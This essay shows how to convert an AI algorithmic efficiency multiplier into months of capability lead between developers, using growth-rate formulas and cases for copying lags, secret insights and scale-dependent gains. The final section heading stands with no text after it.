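# Converting an algorithmic efficiency multiplier into months of capability lead

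## What an efficiency multiplier and a capability lead are

AI developers make their models more capable by using more computation for training and by finding methods that need less computation for the same result. A developer that finds a better method has an advantage while its rivals still use the old one. Researchers usually state the size of the improvement as an efficiency multiplier. If the multiplier is ten, the new method does as well as the old method would with ten times the computation. For comparing competing developers, the more useful measure is the capability lead, which is how many months ahead of its rivals the improvement puts a developer. Converting the multiplier into months requires a logarithm and an estimate of how fast the whole field is improving.

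The reason to bother is a long-running disagreement, which the blogger Scott Alexander laid out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about the future of AI since the 2000s, thinks the decisive system will come from somebody discovering a "secret sauce". The Wright brothers, on this view, did not win by giving the last failed aeroplane four times the wingspan. They built the first one that could fly. Whoever makes the equivalent discovery in AI might then have the field to themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a slightly worse version of any impressive system to exist slightly earlier, and doubts that competing companies would leave an easy tenfold improvement lying around. Many developers would then stay close together. (Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.)

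Both of them argue largely from historical analogies, and Alexander points out that there are enough analogies to support any answer. A narrower, more tractable question is how large a multiplier a single insight would have to provide to put one developer several years ahead of everyone else.

### Training compute and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed that amount in the dataset of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

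Capability is harder to measure. Each benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, covers a limited range of difficulty, and strong models soon score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. The statistical model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all of these numbers together, using only the observed scores, not compute or release dates. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum.

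ECI summarises a model's capabilities in a single number, so it leaves some things out. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being excellent in its own domain. Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. ECI is still much better than any one benchmark for comparing developers over several years.

The conversion depends on how capability grows with training compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, although the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million. Researchers therefore plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, so that every tenfold increase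 takes up the same width and the relationship is close to a straight line.

Those figures are invented, but there is some real evidence for the line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach behind the ECI and then compared their capability scores with training compute. They wrote the relationship as

capability = a · ln(training compute) + b

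where a is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate a, they looked within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average slope was 0.168 on the paper's own scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times the compute is therefore worth about 0.39 units, roughly the distance from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Each family has only four models, however, and the slopes run from 0.12 to 0.20. The straight line is a fair summary of the data, and nobody should lean on its exact steepness.

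### The efficiency multiplier and effective compute

Suppose somebody finds a better method. Anson Ho draws the standard picture in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter piece from February 2026. On the graph of capability against log compute, the old method gives a rising line. The new method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line is further left. The size of that shift gives the efficiency multiplier, k, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

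A developer with enough hardware for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a new method with k = 10 could match the old method's 10²⁶ FLOP model using only 10²⁵ FLOP. Or it could use the full 10²⁶ FLOP to get a model that would require 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed reference method. With the old method as the reference, the full run has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Amodei reports that companies overwhelmingly choose the better model over the saving in compute because more intelligent systems are so valuable, and that choice turns an efficiency gain into a lead.

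The equation above shows what the gain does to capability. With the new method, training compute F works like kF, and

a · ln(kF) + b = a · ln F + b + a · ln k

so capability rises by a · ln k, whatever the size of the run. A hundredfold gain moves a developer only twice as far up the scale as a tenfold gain. Most of what follows about very large insights comes from that fact.

Measuring k for a real method takes more care. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call it the compute-equivalent gain and work it out in four steps:

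1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure performance again, with the same compute C, after adding the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Developers can improve a model after the main training run, for example by teaching it to use tools. Toolformer, a small language model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20×. This doesn't make Toolformer the better model overall, because extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. In a calculation about general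 capability, a gain can be used as the efficiency multiplier k only if it holds across a wide range of tasks.

The two lines may also not be parallel. If the new method's line is steeper, the multiplier grows with the size of the run, and the gain is scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found this when comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The paper therefore treats the multiplier as a function of compute. Any single value of k applies only at a particular scale and relative to a particular reference method. A technique may have a very large multiplier over the methods of 2017 but a very small one over last year's. To estimate a lead over rivals,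 the right comparison is with the methods those rivals are using now.

The graph is misleading in a different way for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. On the graph this looks like a multiplier of 30 or more. But somebody had to train the stronger model first, and distillation does not take the strongest developer beyond that model. It lets followers close a gap with little compute.

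### Background growth

While one developer exploits its insight, everyone else keeps improving at the background growth rate. G is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year of ordinary progress, and g is the natural logarithm of G.

Part of this growth is simply bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, and attributes it to more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better processors. Higher spending explains most of it, about three-quarters on a logarithmic scale: training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year, which multiply to 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. (The chip figure covers only the years since 2023, so the close match is partly luck.)

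The rest is software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. Its gains multiply with the growth in training compute. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), defines effective compute as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add up. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

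Estimates of software progress differ a great deal, so it is safer to work with three cases than with one:

| Case | Training compute, per year | Software, per year | G | g | Growth in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 2.01 | 1.18× |
| Middle | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.71 | 1.25× |
| Fast | 5× | 10× | 50× | 3.91 | 1.39× |

The 2.5× in the slow case matches the current growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. The computing power used in training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely, so 2.5× is a reasonable guess for a slowdown.

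Ordinary progress already includes new efficiency improvements. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds its own multipliers, often around 1.2×, sometimes around 2× and occasionally around 10×. A developer that finds a 1.2× improvement while its rivals find others of the same size does not gain on them. So k measures a lead only if it includes just the part of a developer's improvement that its rivals have not matched.

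### Leads in months, looking backward and forward

A lead is the gap between two developers' capabilities, expressed in months of ordinary progress. ECI points would be a poor unit. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Months are easier to interpret, though they depend on the pace of the field. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without reasoning training had advanced by 6 points a year. A lead of seven points equals six months at the newer pace and fourteen months at the older one.

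*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a capability lead in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The two gaps are equal if both developers advance steadily at the same speed, but they differ after a sudden insight.

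Suppose two developers are both at 160 points on 1 January and each gains one point a month. That day, one of them finds a method worth six points and jumps to 166. The backward-looking gap is practically zero, since the leader was at 160 the day before. The forward-looking gap is six months, because the follower needs that long to reach 166. By 1 July the leader is at 172 and the follower is at 166, which the leader reached on 1 January, so both gaps are six months. If the follower gained only three-quarters of a point a month, the initial forward-looking gap would have been eight months. The lead that an insight creates is therefore entirely forward-looking at first, and comparing the follower with the leader's past models won't show it until some time has passed.

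Something similar appears in real models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.3. The frontier passed that level between GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March (158.6), so the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended Moonshot's own trend to the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April at an estimated 161 points. The trend reaches that level in late December, 8.6 months after the launch, with a 90% interval from 7.1 to 10.6 months. Mythos Preview doesn't affect the backward-looking figure, because Kimi K3 scored too far below it.

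The forward-looking number is a forecast based on a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, so it may be somewhat too high. The backward-looking number is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and at 14 points a year those five points equal about four months.

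## From multiplier to months when nobody copies

Consider two developers, a leader and a follower, with the same effective compute E₀ and the same background growth rate g. At time zero the leader starts using a method with efficiency multiplier k. The follower carries on without it and never copies it, which is unrealistic for most insights but keeps the arithmetic clean. After t years their effective compute is

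follower: E₀ · e^(gt)

leader: k · E₀ · e^(gt)

The follower will reach the leader's present level after some further time T, once ordinary growth has made up the factor k:

E₀ · e^(g(t + T)) = k · E₀ · e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by E₀ · e^(gt) leaves e^(gT) = k, and taking logarithms gives the rule:

T = ln k / g years, or 12 · ln k / ln G months

On a graph against time, the leader's curve has the same shape as the follower's and runs T years ahead of it.

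The rule is about effective compute, but it also holds for capability, provided that equal effective compute gives both developers equally capable models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats capability as a function of effective compute and assumes only that the function is differentiable. The rule requires only that capability rise with effective compute, at whatever rate, so the uncertain slope of the line fitted to the LLaMA models doesn't affect the result.

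Applied to the three reference cases, the rule gives these leads in months:

| Efficiency multiplier k | Slow (G = 7.5×) | Middle (G = 15×) | Fast (G = 50×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2× | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 13.7 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 100× | 27.4 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same conversion at a much larger scale. Its author guesses that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, and equates this growth to about five years of ordinary progress at 15× a year. The rule gives ln(10⁶) / ln 15, which is 5.1 years.

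### Why the lead is logarithmic and why it lasts

A hundredfold gain gives a lead only twice as long as a tenfold gain does, because the follower's growth compounds. In the middle case, the follower multiplies its effective compute by ten in 10.2 months, and by ten again in the next 10.2. Each doubling of k adds 3.1 months to the lead, whether it takes k from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100.

The months from separate insights add up only if their multipliers multiply, and often they don't. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements to the Transformer one at a time, and the separate results implied a combined gain of 3.55×. Reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. In the middle case, 3.55× converts to 5.6 months and 1.33× to 1.3 months, so a developer with many small multipliers has a smaller lead than the sum of the months for each one.

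The formula no longer contains the time t, so the lead stays the same as long as both developers grow equally fast. The leader needs another insight to get further ahead. Suppose the leader has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and the follower has 10²⁶. After a year of middle-case growth, they have 1.5 × 10²⁸ and 1.5 × 10²⁷. The difference in FLOP is fifteen times larger, but the ratio is still ten and the follower is still 10.2 months behind.

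Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in training compute also stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from new tricks. When developers start with different amounts of compute, the rule therefore has to multiply k by the ratio of the innovator's training compute to its rival's before taking the logarithm. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs a 10× insight to draw level, and a 100× insight would give it a lead of 10.2 months rather than 20.4. As an example of a gap this large, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, although that spending covers experiments and other uses as well as final training runs.

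### Slower growth makes the same insight worth more

An insight puts the leader a fixed distance ahead, and the length of the lead in months depends on how fast the follower covers that distance. A tenfold gain therefore gives a lead almost twice as long in the slow case as in the fast one.

Compute growth could well slow. Epoch AI models a future in which each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to build it. Companies could keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the stock, but not for much longer.

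The slow case assumes that training compute grows 2.5× a year while software progress continues at 3×, which may overstate how fast the follower catches up. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and in their model halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of capability. If they are right, a fall in compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year would eventually slow software progress from 3× to about 1.9×. G would then be 4.7×, and a tenfold insight would be worth 17.9 months instead of 13.7. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They checked only one part of the model, the straight-line relation between compute and capability on logarithmic scales, in two model families, and found some levelling off at the top. They also leave human research labour out of the main version, and they exclude by construction a feedback loop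 in which AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

A slowdown also lengthens existing leads. If a leader is ten times ahead when growth falls from 15× to 7.5× a year, the follower's wait rises from 10.2 to 13.7 months, even though neither developer has discovered anything.

### When the two developers grow at different rates

In that example the backward-looking gap would still be 10.2 months just after the slowdown, since the leader had covered the tenfold distance at the old pace. The two gaps need different growth rates. If R is the present ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, then

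forward-looking gap = ln R / (the follower's future growth rate)

backward-looking gap = ln R / (the leader's past growth rate)

The second formula works only if the leader covered the distance by steady growth and not in one jump.

Epoch AI calculated a forward-looking gap of this kind for training compute, using data from January 2025. The training compute of the largest language models developed in China had grown by 2.9× a year since late 2021, against 4.8× a year for those developed elsewhere. At 2.9× a year, the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the level that the other trend had already reached. This is an 8.4× increase in compute, which developers outside China had achieved in about 16 months at 4.8× a year. The same gap was therefore 24 months looking forward and 16 months looking backward. The ratio between the trends was also growing by 1.66× a year, enough to add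 5.7 months a year to the forward-looking gap.

Neither gap measures how long the follower takes to catch up, because the leader keeps improving. Suppose the leader has a tenfold advantage and its efficiency grows 15× a year, while the follower's grows 20×. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 9.2 months, but catching up with the leader takes ln 10 / (ln 20 − ln 15), or eight years. If both grow at the same rate, the follower never catches up.

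### Insights that raise the growth rate

So far the insight has been a single step. Some discoveries might instead speed up everything the leader does afterwards, for example a better way to run experiments. Suppose that such a discovery raises the leader's growth from 15× to 30× a year while the follower stays at 15×. After one year the leader has twice the follower's effective compute, after two years four times, and after t years 2^t times. The forward-looking gap is therefore

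12 · t · ln 2 / ln 15 months

or about 3.1 months for each year that passes. This is slow at first. It takes 3.3 years to build the lead that a one-off tenfold gain provides immediately, but after that the faster grower is further ahead and keeps pulling away.

Epoch AI expects that frontier companies may widen their capability lead by running more copies of the best models on their own research, even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the effect perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Redwood Research's guess for an extreme case is six orders of magnitude of efficiency gains in a year. If one company managed that while its rival continued at 15×, it would finish the year 4.1 years ahead at the rival's pace. How long that lead lasted would depend largely on whether the rival automated its own research a few months later,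 which the simple rule can't predict.

### Gains that grow with scale

A lead can also widen without any change in how fast the leader finds new methods. If the method is scale-dependent, its multiplier rises as training runs get larger. A simple form is

f(C) = a · C^b

where C is the leader's own training compute and f(C) is the multiplier at that size. (The constants a and b belong to the method here, and have nothing to do with the slope and intercept of the capability line.) With b = 0 the gain is the same at every scale. With b = 0.2, training compute growing at 5× a year raises the multiplier by 5^0.2, or 1.38×, each year. In the middle case that adds 1.4 months a year to the lead, so a method worth 10.2 months today would be worth 14.5 in three years.

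There is one well-studied example to compare this with. Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible part of the Transformer's prediction error falls with training compute to the power 0.093, while for the older LSTM the power is 0.067. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The multiplier grows as C^0.39. For a developer that had the Transformer to itself, this would add 2.8 months a year under middle-case growth, about twice the b = 0.2 figure. (The paper defines f by the old method's compute rather than the new one's, and the exponent on that definition is 0.28. Anyone borrowing an exponent should check which it is.)

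The experiments used no model above 29 million parameters, and the results at larger scales are sensitive to assumptions, so the direction of the effect seems much more certain than its size. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate of total efficiency gains by 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

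Not every scale-dependent gain follows a power law. Developers once put most extra compute into larger models, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. The Chinchilla paper later showed that training data should grow in proportion to model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change gave a 3.7× efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that it gave almost no gain around 10²⁰ FLOP.

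Forethought also imagines a method that gives 3× today and 100× with the training compute of the future. In the middle case, its lead would grow from 4.9 to 20.4 months. This is possible, but if the multiplier grew with the Transformer's exponent, training compute would have to increase about 8,000-fold, which takes five or six years at 5× a year. As the advantage grows, even a clumsy version of the method starts to beat the old method, so rivals become more likely to discover it independently.

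Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. With b = −0.2, the lead would shrink by 1.4 months a year, and a tenfold gain would disappear in about seven years.

### Efficiency spent on cheaper models

The rule also assumes that the leader uses the whole gain to train a more capable model, rather than to train the same model for less money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes the performance effect, which gives a developer a better model at the same cost, from the access effect, which lets more developers afford a model of a given quality. Only the performance effect puts a developer ahead at the frontier.

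Mixtures are easy to handle. If the leader cuts its training compute by a factor m, the multiplier that counts towards the lead is k/m, and

T = ln(k/m) / g

With k = 10, a developer that trains on a fifth of its former compute keeps a multiplier of 2, so its middle-case lead is 3.1 months instead of 10.2. If it cuts its compute tenfold, it has no lead, though its product may be very profitable.

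The same innovation can help one developer catch up with less compute and help another advance the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an example. According to Epoch AI, it matched or exceeded Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Matching an existing model with less compute creates no lead. But Epoch AI expects V3's main innovations, such as a more efficient form of the attention mechanism, to also improve performance at unprecedented scales. A developer with a much larger cluster could therefore use them to advance the frontier.

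### Counting the same progress twice

Most of V3's tenfold saving doesn't belong in k, because it was progress that other developers were making too. Entering the whole saving as k = 10 would credit DeepSeek with a 10.2-month insight, which is too much. Amodei estimated at the time that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was already falling by about 4× a year, so he expected a model 3 to 4 times cheaper than the US models of a year earlier. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2, so a model that cost about 8 times less would have been on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing about export controls, so his factor of 2 deserves some suspicion, but his method is right.

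*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Transformer gave a 7.2× efficiency gain, and describes this as nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The rule gives 8.7 months in the middle case. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The paper divides by software progress alone, which in its data doubled efficiency every 8.4 months, so two years is how long the field would have needed without any extra compute. A rival that is also building larger training runs would match the gain sooner, so a competitive lead has to be calculated with the full G, which includes growth in compute.

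The 2012 to 2023 trend already includes the Transformer. A forecaster who extends it and then adds another Transformer-sized jump for the leader is assuming two such jumps, because the trend already contains one. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the full trend and letting k stand only for the leader's excess over it, or by removing rare large insights from the trend for both developers and then adding the leader's insight separately.

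How much this matters depends on how much of the progress came from a few large innovations. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct an efficiency gain of 2.1× a year over the same period and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla change. The remaining improvements amount to about 1.09× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, an insight that raises efficiency tenfold gives a lead of 11.8 months over a follower that keeps up with the full trend and 16.3 months over one that gets only the smaller improvements. The second figure is probably too high, because the reconstruction leaves out gains from better training data, which the follower would also be making.

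Redwood Research warns that the unit of measurement can also change when a forecast follows a period in which AI was already speeding up research. Suppose AI systems go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers in one year, while progress runs at three times its ordinary speed. That step took three years of ordinary progress, so five more years of ordinary progress would equal about 1.7 such steps, not the five that a forecaster who forgot the acceleration would expect.

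A subtler error comes from combining estimates that use different reference methods. Suppose a follower uses Transformers, increases its training compute by 5× a year and finds no new methods. Measured against other Transformers, its effective compute grows by 5× a year, and a tenfold insight puts it 17.2 months behind. Measured against LSTMs, its effective compute grows by 5^1.39, or 9.3×, a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. The insight is also larger on that measure, at 10^1.39, or 24×, so the lead is still 17.2 months. But combining the 10× from a comparison with current models and the 9.3× from a historical trend that starts with LSTMs gives 12.4 months, which is almost five months too short.

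## What copying does to the lead

The rule ln k / g assumes a follower that never copies the insight. Suppose instead that the follower copies all of it after a copying lag d, the time from the leader's first use of the method to a rival's finished model that uses it. The leader still has k · E₀ · e^(gt), but now

follower: E₀ · e^(gt) before time d, and k · E₀ · e^(gt) afterwards

The lead stays at ln k / g until the rival's new model is ready, then drops to zero. Its duration depends on d, not on k. In the middle case with a six-month lag, a twofold insight puts the leader 3.1 months ahead and a thousandfold insight puts it 30.6 months ahead, but either lead lasts six months.

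With copying, the follower reaches the leader's initial post-insight level after ln k / g or d, whichever is shorter. For the thousandfold insight, this cuts the wait from 30.6 months to six. The wait for later capabilities is shorter still, since the follower reaches in month six what the leader reached in month four. For the twofold insight, ordinary growth brings the follower to the initial level in 3.1 months, before its copy is ready, although the leader has improved further by then. The two times are equal at k = 3.9, which is half a year of middle-case growth. Above that, a larger insight makes the leader's models better but doesn't make the follower wait any longer.

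### What the copying lag consists of

A rival has to learn that the method works, reconstruct it and train a new model with it. Epoch AI assumes the training run takes about three months, so even a rival that fully understood the method on the day of the leader's release would lag by about three months. If the leader uses the method internally before releasing anything, those months add to the lead.

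The first step can be very quick. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's success shows the others that something is possible, and they work hard to reimplement it. This requires that outsiders can see what happened. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, in which case rivals don't know there is anything to copy.

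A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code takes longer to reconstruct than an idea that fits into a few sentences. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. The Transformer's attention mechanism, for example, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A large k is therefore not enough reason to forecast a longer lag.

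Other industries give a rough comparison. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. Those figures don't include the time a rival would then have needed to build something with the information.

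The lead can also end without copying. A rival may discover the method independently, so d is the time until a rival copies it or discovers it, whichever happens first. The whole field may also move to a better method that replaces the leader's secret instead of adding to it, and then k gives no lead even if nobody ever learned the secret. With several rivals, the lead over the closest one lasts only until the first of them has the method.

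### Gradual and partial copying

Knowledge may also leak a little at a time. If the follower closes half of the remaining gap in log effective compute every h months, the lead after t months is

lead = (12 · ln k / ln G) · 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of six months, a 10.2-month lead shrinks to 5.1 months after half a year and about 2.6 months after a year. The follower's efficiency multiplier reaches 3.2× after six months and 5.6× after twelve, compared with the leader's 10×. Copying and ordinary growth together bring the follower to the leader's initial capability level in 5.4 months.

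This lead never quite reaches zero, so its duration depends on the smallest lead one counts. The lead from a tenfold insight falls below one month after about 20 months. A hundredfold insight starts with twice the lead, so it takes one half-life longer, or about 26 months, to fall that far.

Published half-lives differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower country that closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a half-life of about 6.5 months. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on competition between economic blocs, illustrates the decay of a technology gap with a half-life of about five years, which would leave 8.9 of the 10.2 months after a year. Neither number is a measurement. Gan chose the rate to fit a forecasting group's scenario and measures the gap on a capability index, so the rate doesn't carry over exactly to effective compute.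 The choice of half-life still matters a great deal, because after a year a tenfold insight with a five-year half-life leaves a longer lead than a hundredfold insight with a six-month half-life.

A rival might also copy part of the insight and never get the rest. If the leader's method gives 10× and the copy gives 5×, the lead falls from 10.2 months to 3.1. The lead depends on the logarithm of the multiplier, so getting half of the multiplier removes 70% of the lead.

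### A steady stream of secret insights

A leader that keeps finding new methods can stay ahead even if rivals copy all the old ones. The two usual models of this go back to *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), which sought to explain why better-educated farmers adopted new techniques earlier. In the first model, the technology in use is the best that was available a fixed number of years ago.

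For AI developers, let s be the yearly rate at which the leader's own secret insights raise the logarithm of its effective compute. The follower has every insight older than d and lacks the more recent ones, which add up to s · d. Dividing by the background growth rate converts this into time:

lead = s · d / g = d × (s / g)

The fraction s / g is the leader's secret software gains as a share of all growth in log effective compute. Larger training runs and published methods benefit both developers at once, so they appear only in g.

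In the middle case, software accounts for ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of the growth. With a six-month lag, the lead is about 2.4 months if all software progress is the leader's secret and 1.2 months if half of it is. The other cases give somewhat longer leads, because software makes up more of the growth in them:

| Copying lag | Share of software progress that is the leader's secret | Slow | Middle | Fast |
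|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | Half | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | All | 6.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | Half | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

A lead of this kind cannot exceed d on average, since s cannot exceed g. It would equal d only if compute did not grow and all progress came from the leader's secrets. A single large insight can temporarily push the lead above d, as in the thousandfold example, but the formula still gives the average. Suppose software progress of 3× a year arrives as one tenfold insight every 25 months, always from the same leader. With a six-month lag, the leader is 10.2 months ahead for six months and level with its rival for the next 19. The average lead is again 2.4 months.

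In the second Nelson–Phelps model, the follower adopts technology faster the further behind it is, and the gap settles at the growth rate divided by the diffusion rate. The equivalent for log effective compute is

lead = (s / g) × h / ln 2

which gives 3.5 months in the middle case with a six-month half-life and all software progress secret. This is longer than the 2.4 months for a fixed six-month lag because a half-life of six months means an average delay of 8.7 months.

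Rivals have secrets too. If the follower's own secret insights add s_F a year, and each developer copies the other after the same lag, then

lead = d × (s − s_F) / g

Suppose the leader's secrets make up half of software progress and the follower's a quarter. With a six-month copying lag, the middle-case lead is then 0.6 months. If both have equally many secrets, there is no lead. Epoch AI notes that developers with a lot of compute can copy those with less, especially those that publish their models. If the leader needs three months to copy its rival and the rival still needs six, the lead grows from 0.6 to 0.9 months.

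The secret share is hard to estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. Between the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 on a log-odds scale, which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. More compute contributed 2.9, progress shared by the whole field 0.7 and company-specific efficiency 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. Excluding the model-specific factors, company-specific efficiency makes up about 8% of the gain. With a six-month lag, a secret share of 8% would give a lead of about half a month.

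That probably takes the figures too literally. The 0.3 is the difference in efficiency between Meta and OpenAI, not the rate at which one company discovers secrets, and the model-specific item could include new secrets. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of training compute for several large proprietary models. But Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* also argues that AI companies probably don't get much advantage from secret methods, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, aren't far behind despite less compute and worse data. On this evidence, the rows of the table in which half of software progress is secret look more realistic than those in which all of it is.

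The lag may be longer than six months, though. Across the whole sample, company-specific effects explain 14% of the differences in performance, and Mertens and colleagues infer that technology may diffuse more slowly than people often assume.

### Followers that depend on the leader

The background growth rate partly consists of copying, so it can fall if the leader slows down. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by closing a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

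ln(1 + u) / δ months

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. As the follower gets closer there is less left to copy, and in the end it has only its own research. Gan starts from a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In the simple version with constant research speed, this implies u = 3.9, so copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The percentage follows from the assumed six and twelve months, and isn't evidence of how much real followers copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, applies the same mechanism to policy: if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

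Perfect secrecy would also slow the follower. If the leader kept half of software progress in the middle case secret forever, the follower's effective compute would grow 8.7× a year instead of 15×. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that followers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. In effective compute, the follower would eventually reach any fixed level, but it would not catch up with the leader, whose lead would grow by 3.1 months every year. If the follower could copy the leader's secrets, even after a long lag, the lead would stop growing.

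Sytsma describes a case where the lead can grow despite copying. The leader's better technology leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. Suppose the gap in technology and the gap in use would each shrink by 14% a year if left alone. When neither hardware nor capital holds the leader back, the lead grows if each gap widens the other at a rate of more than 14% a year. Self-improving AI isn't required, although it could produce the same result on its own.

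### Compute advantages

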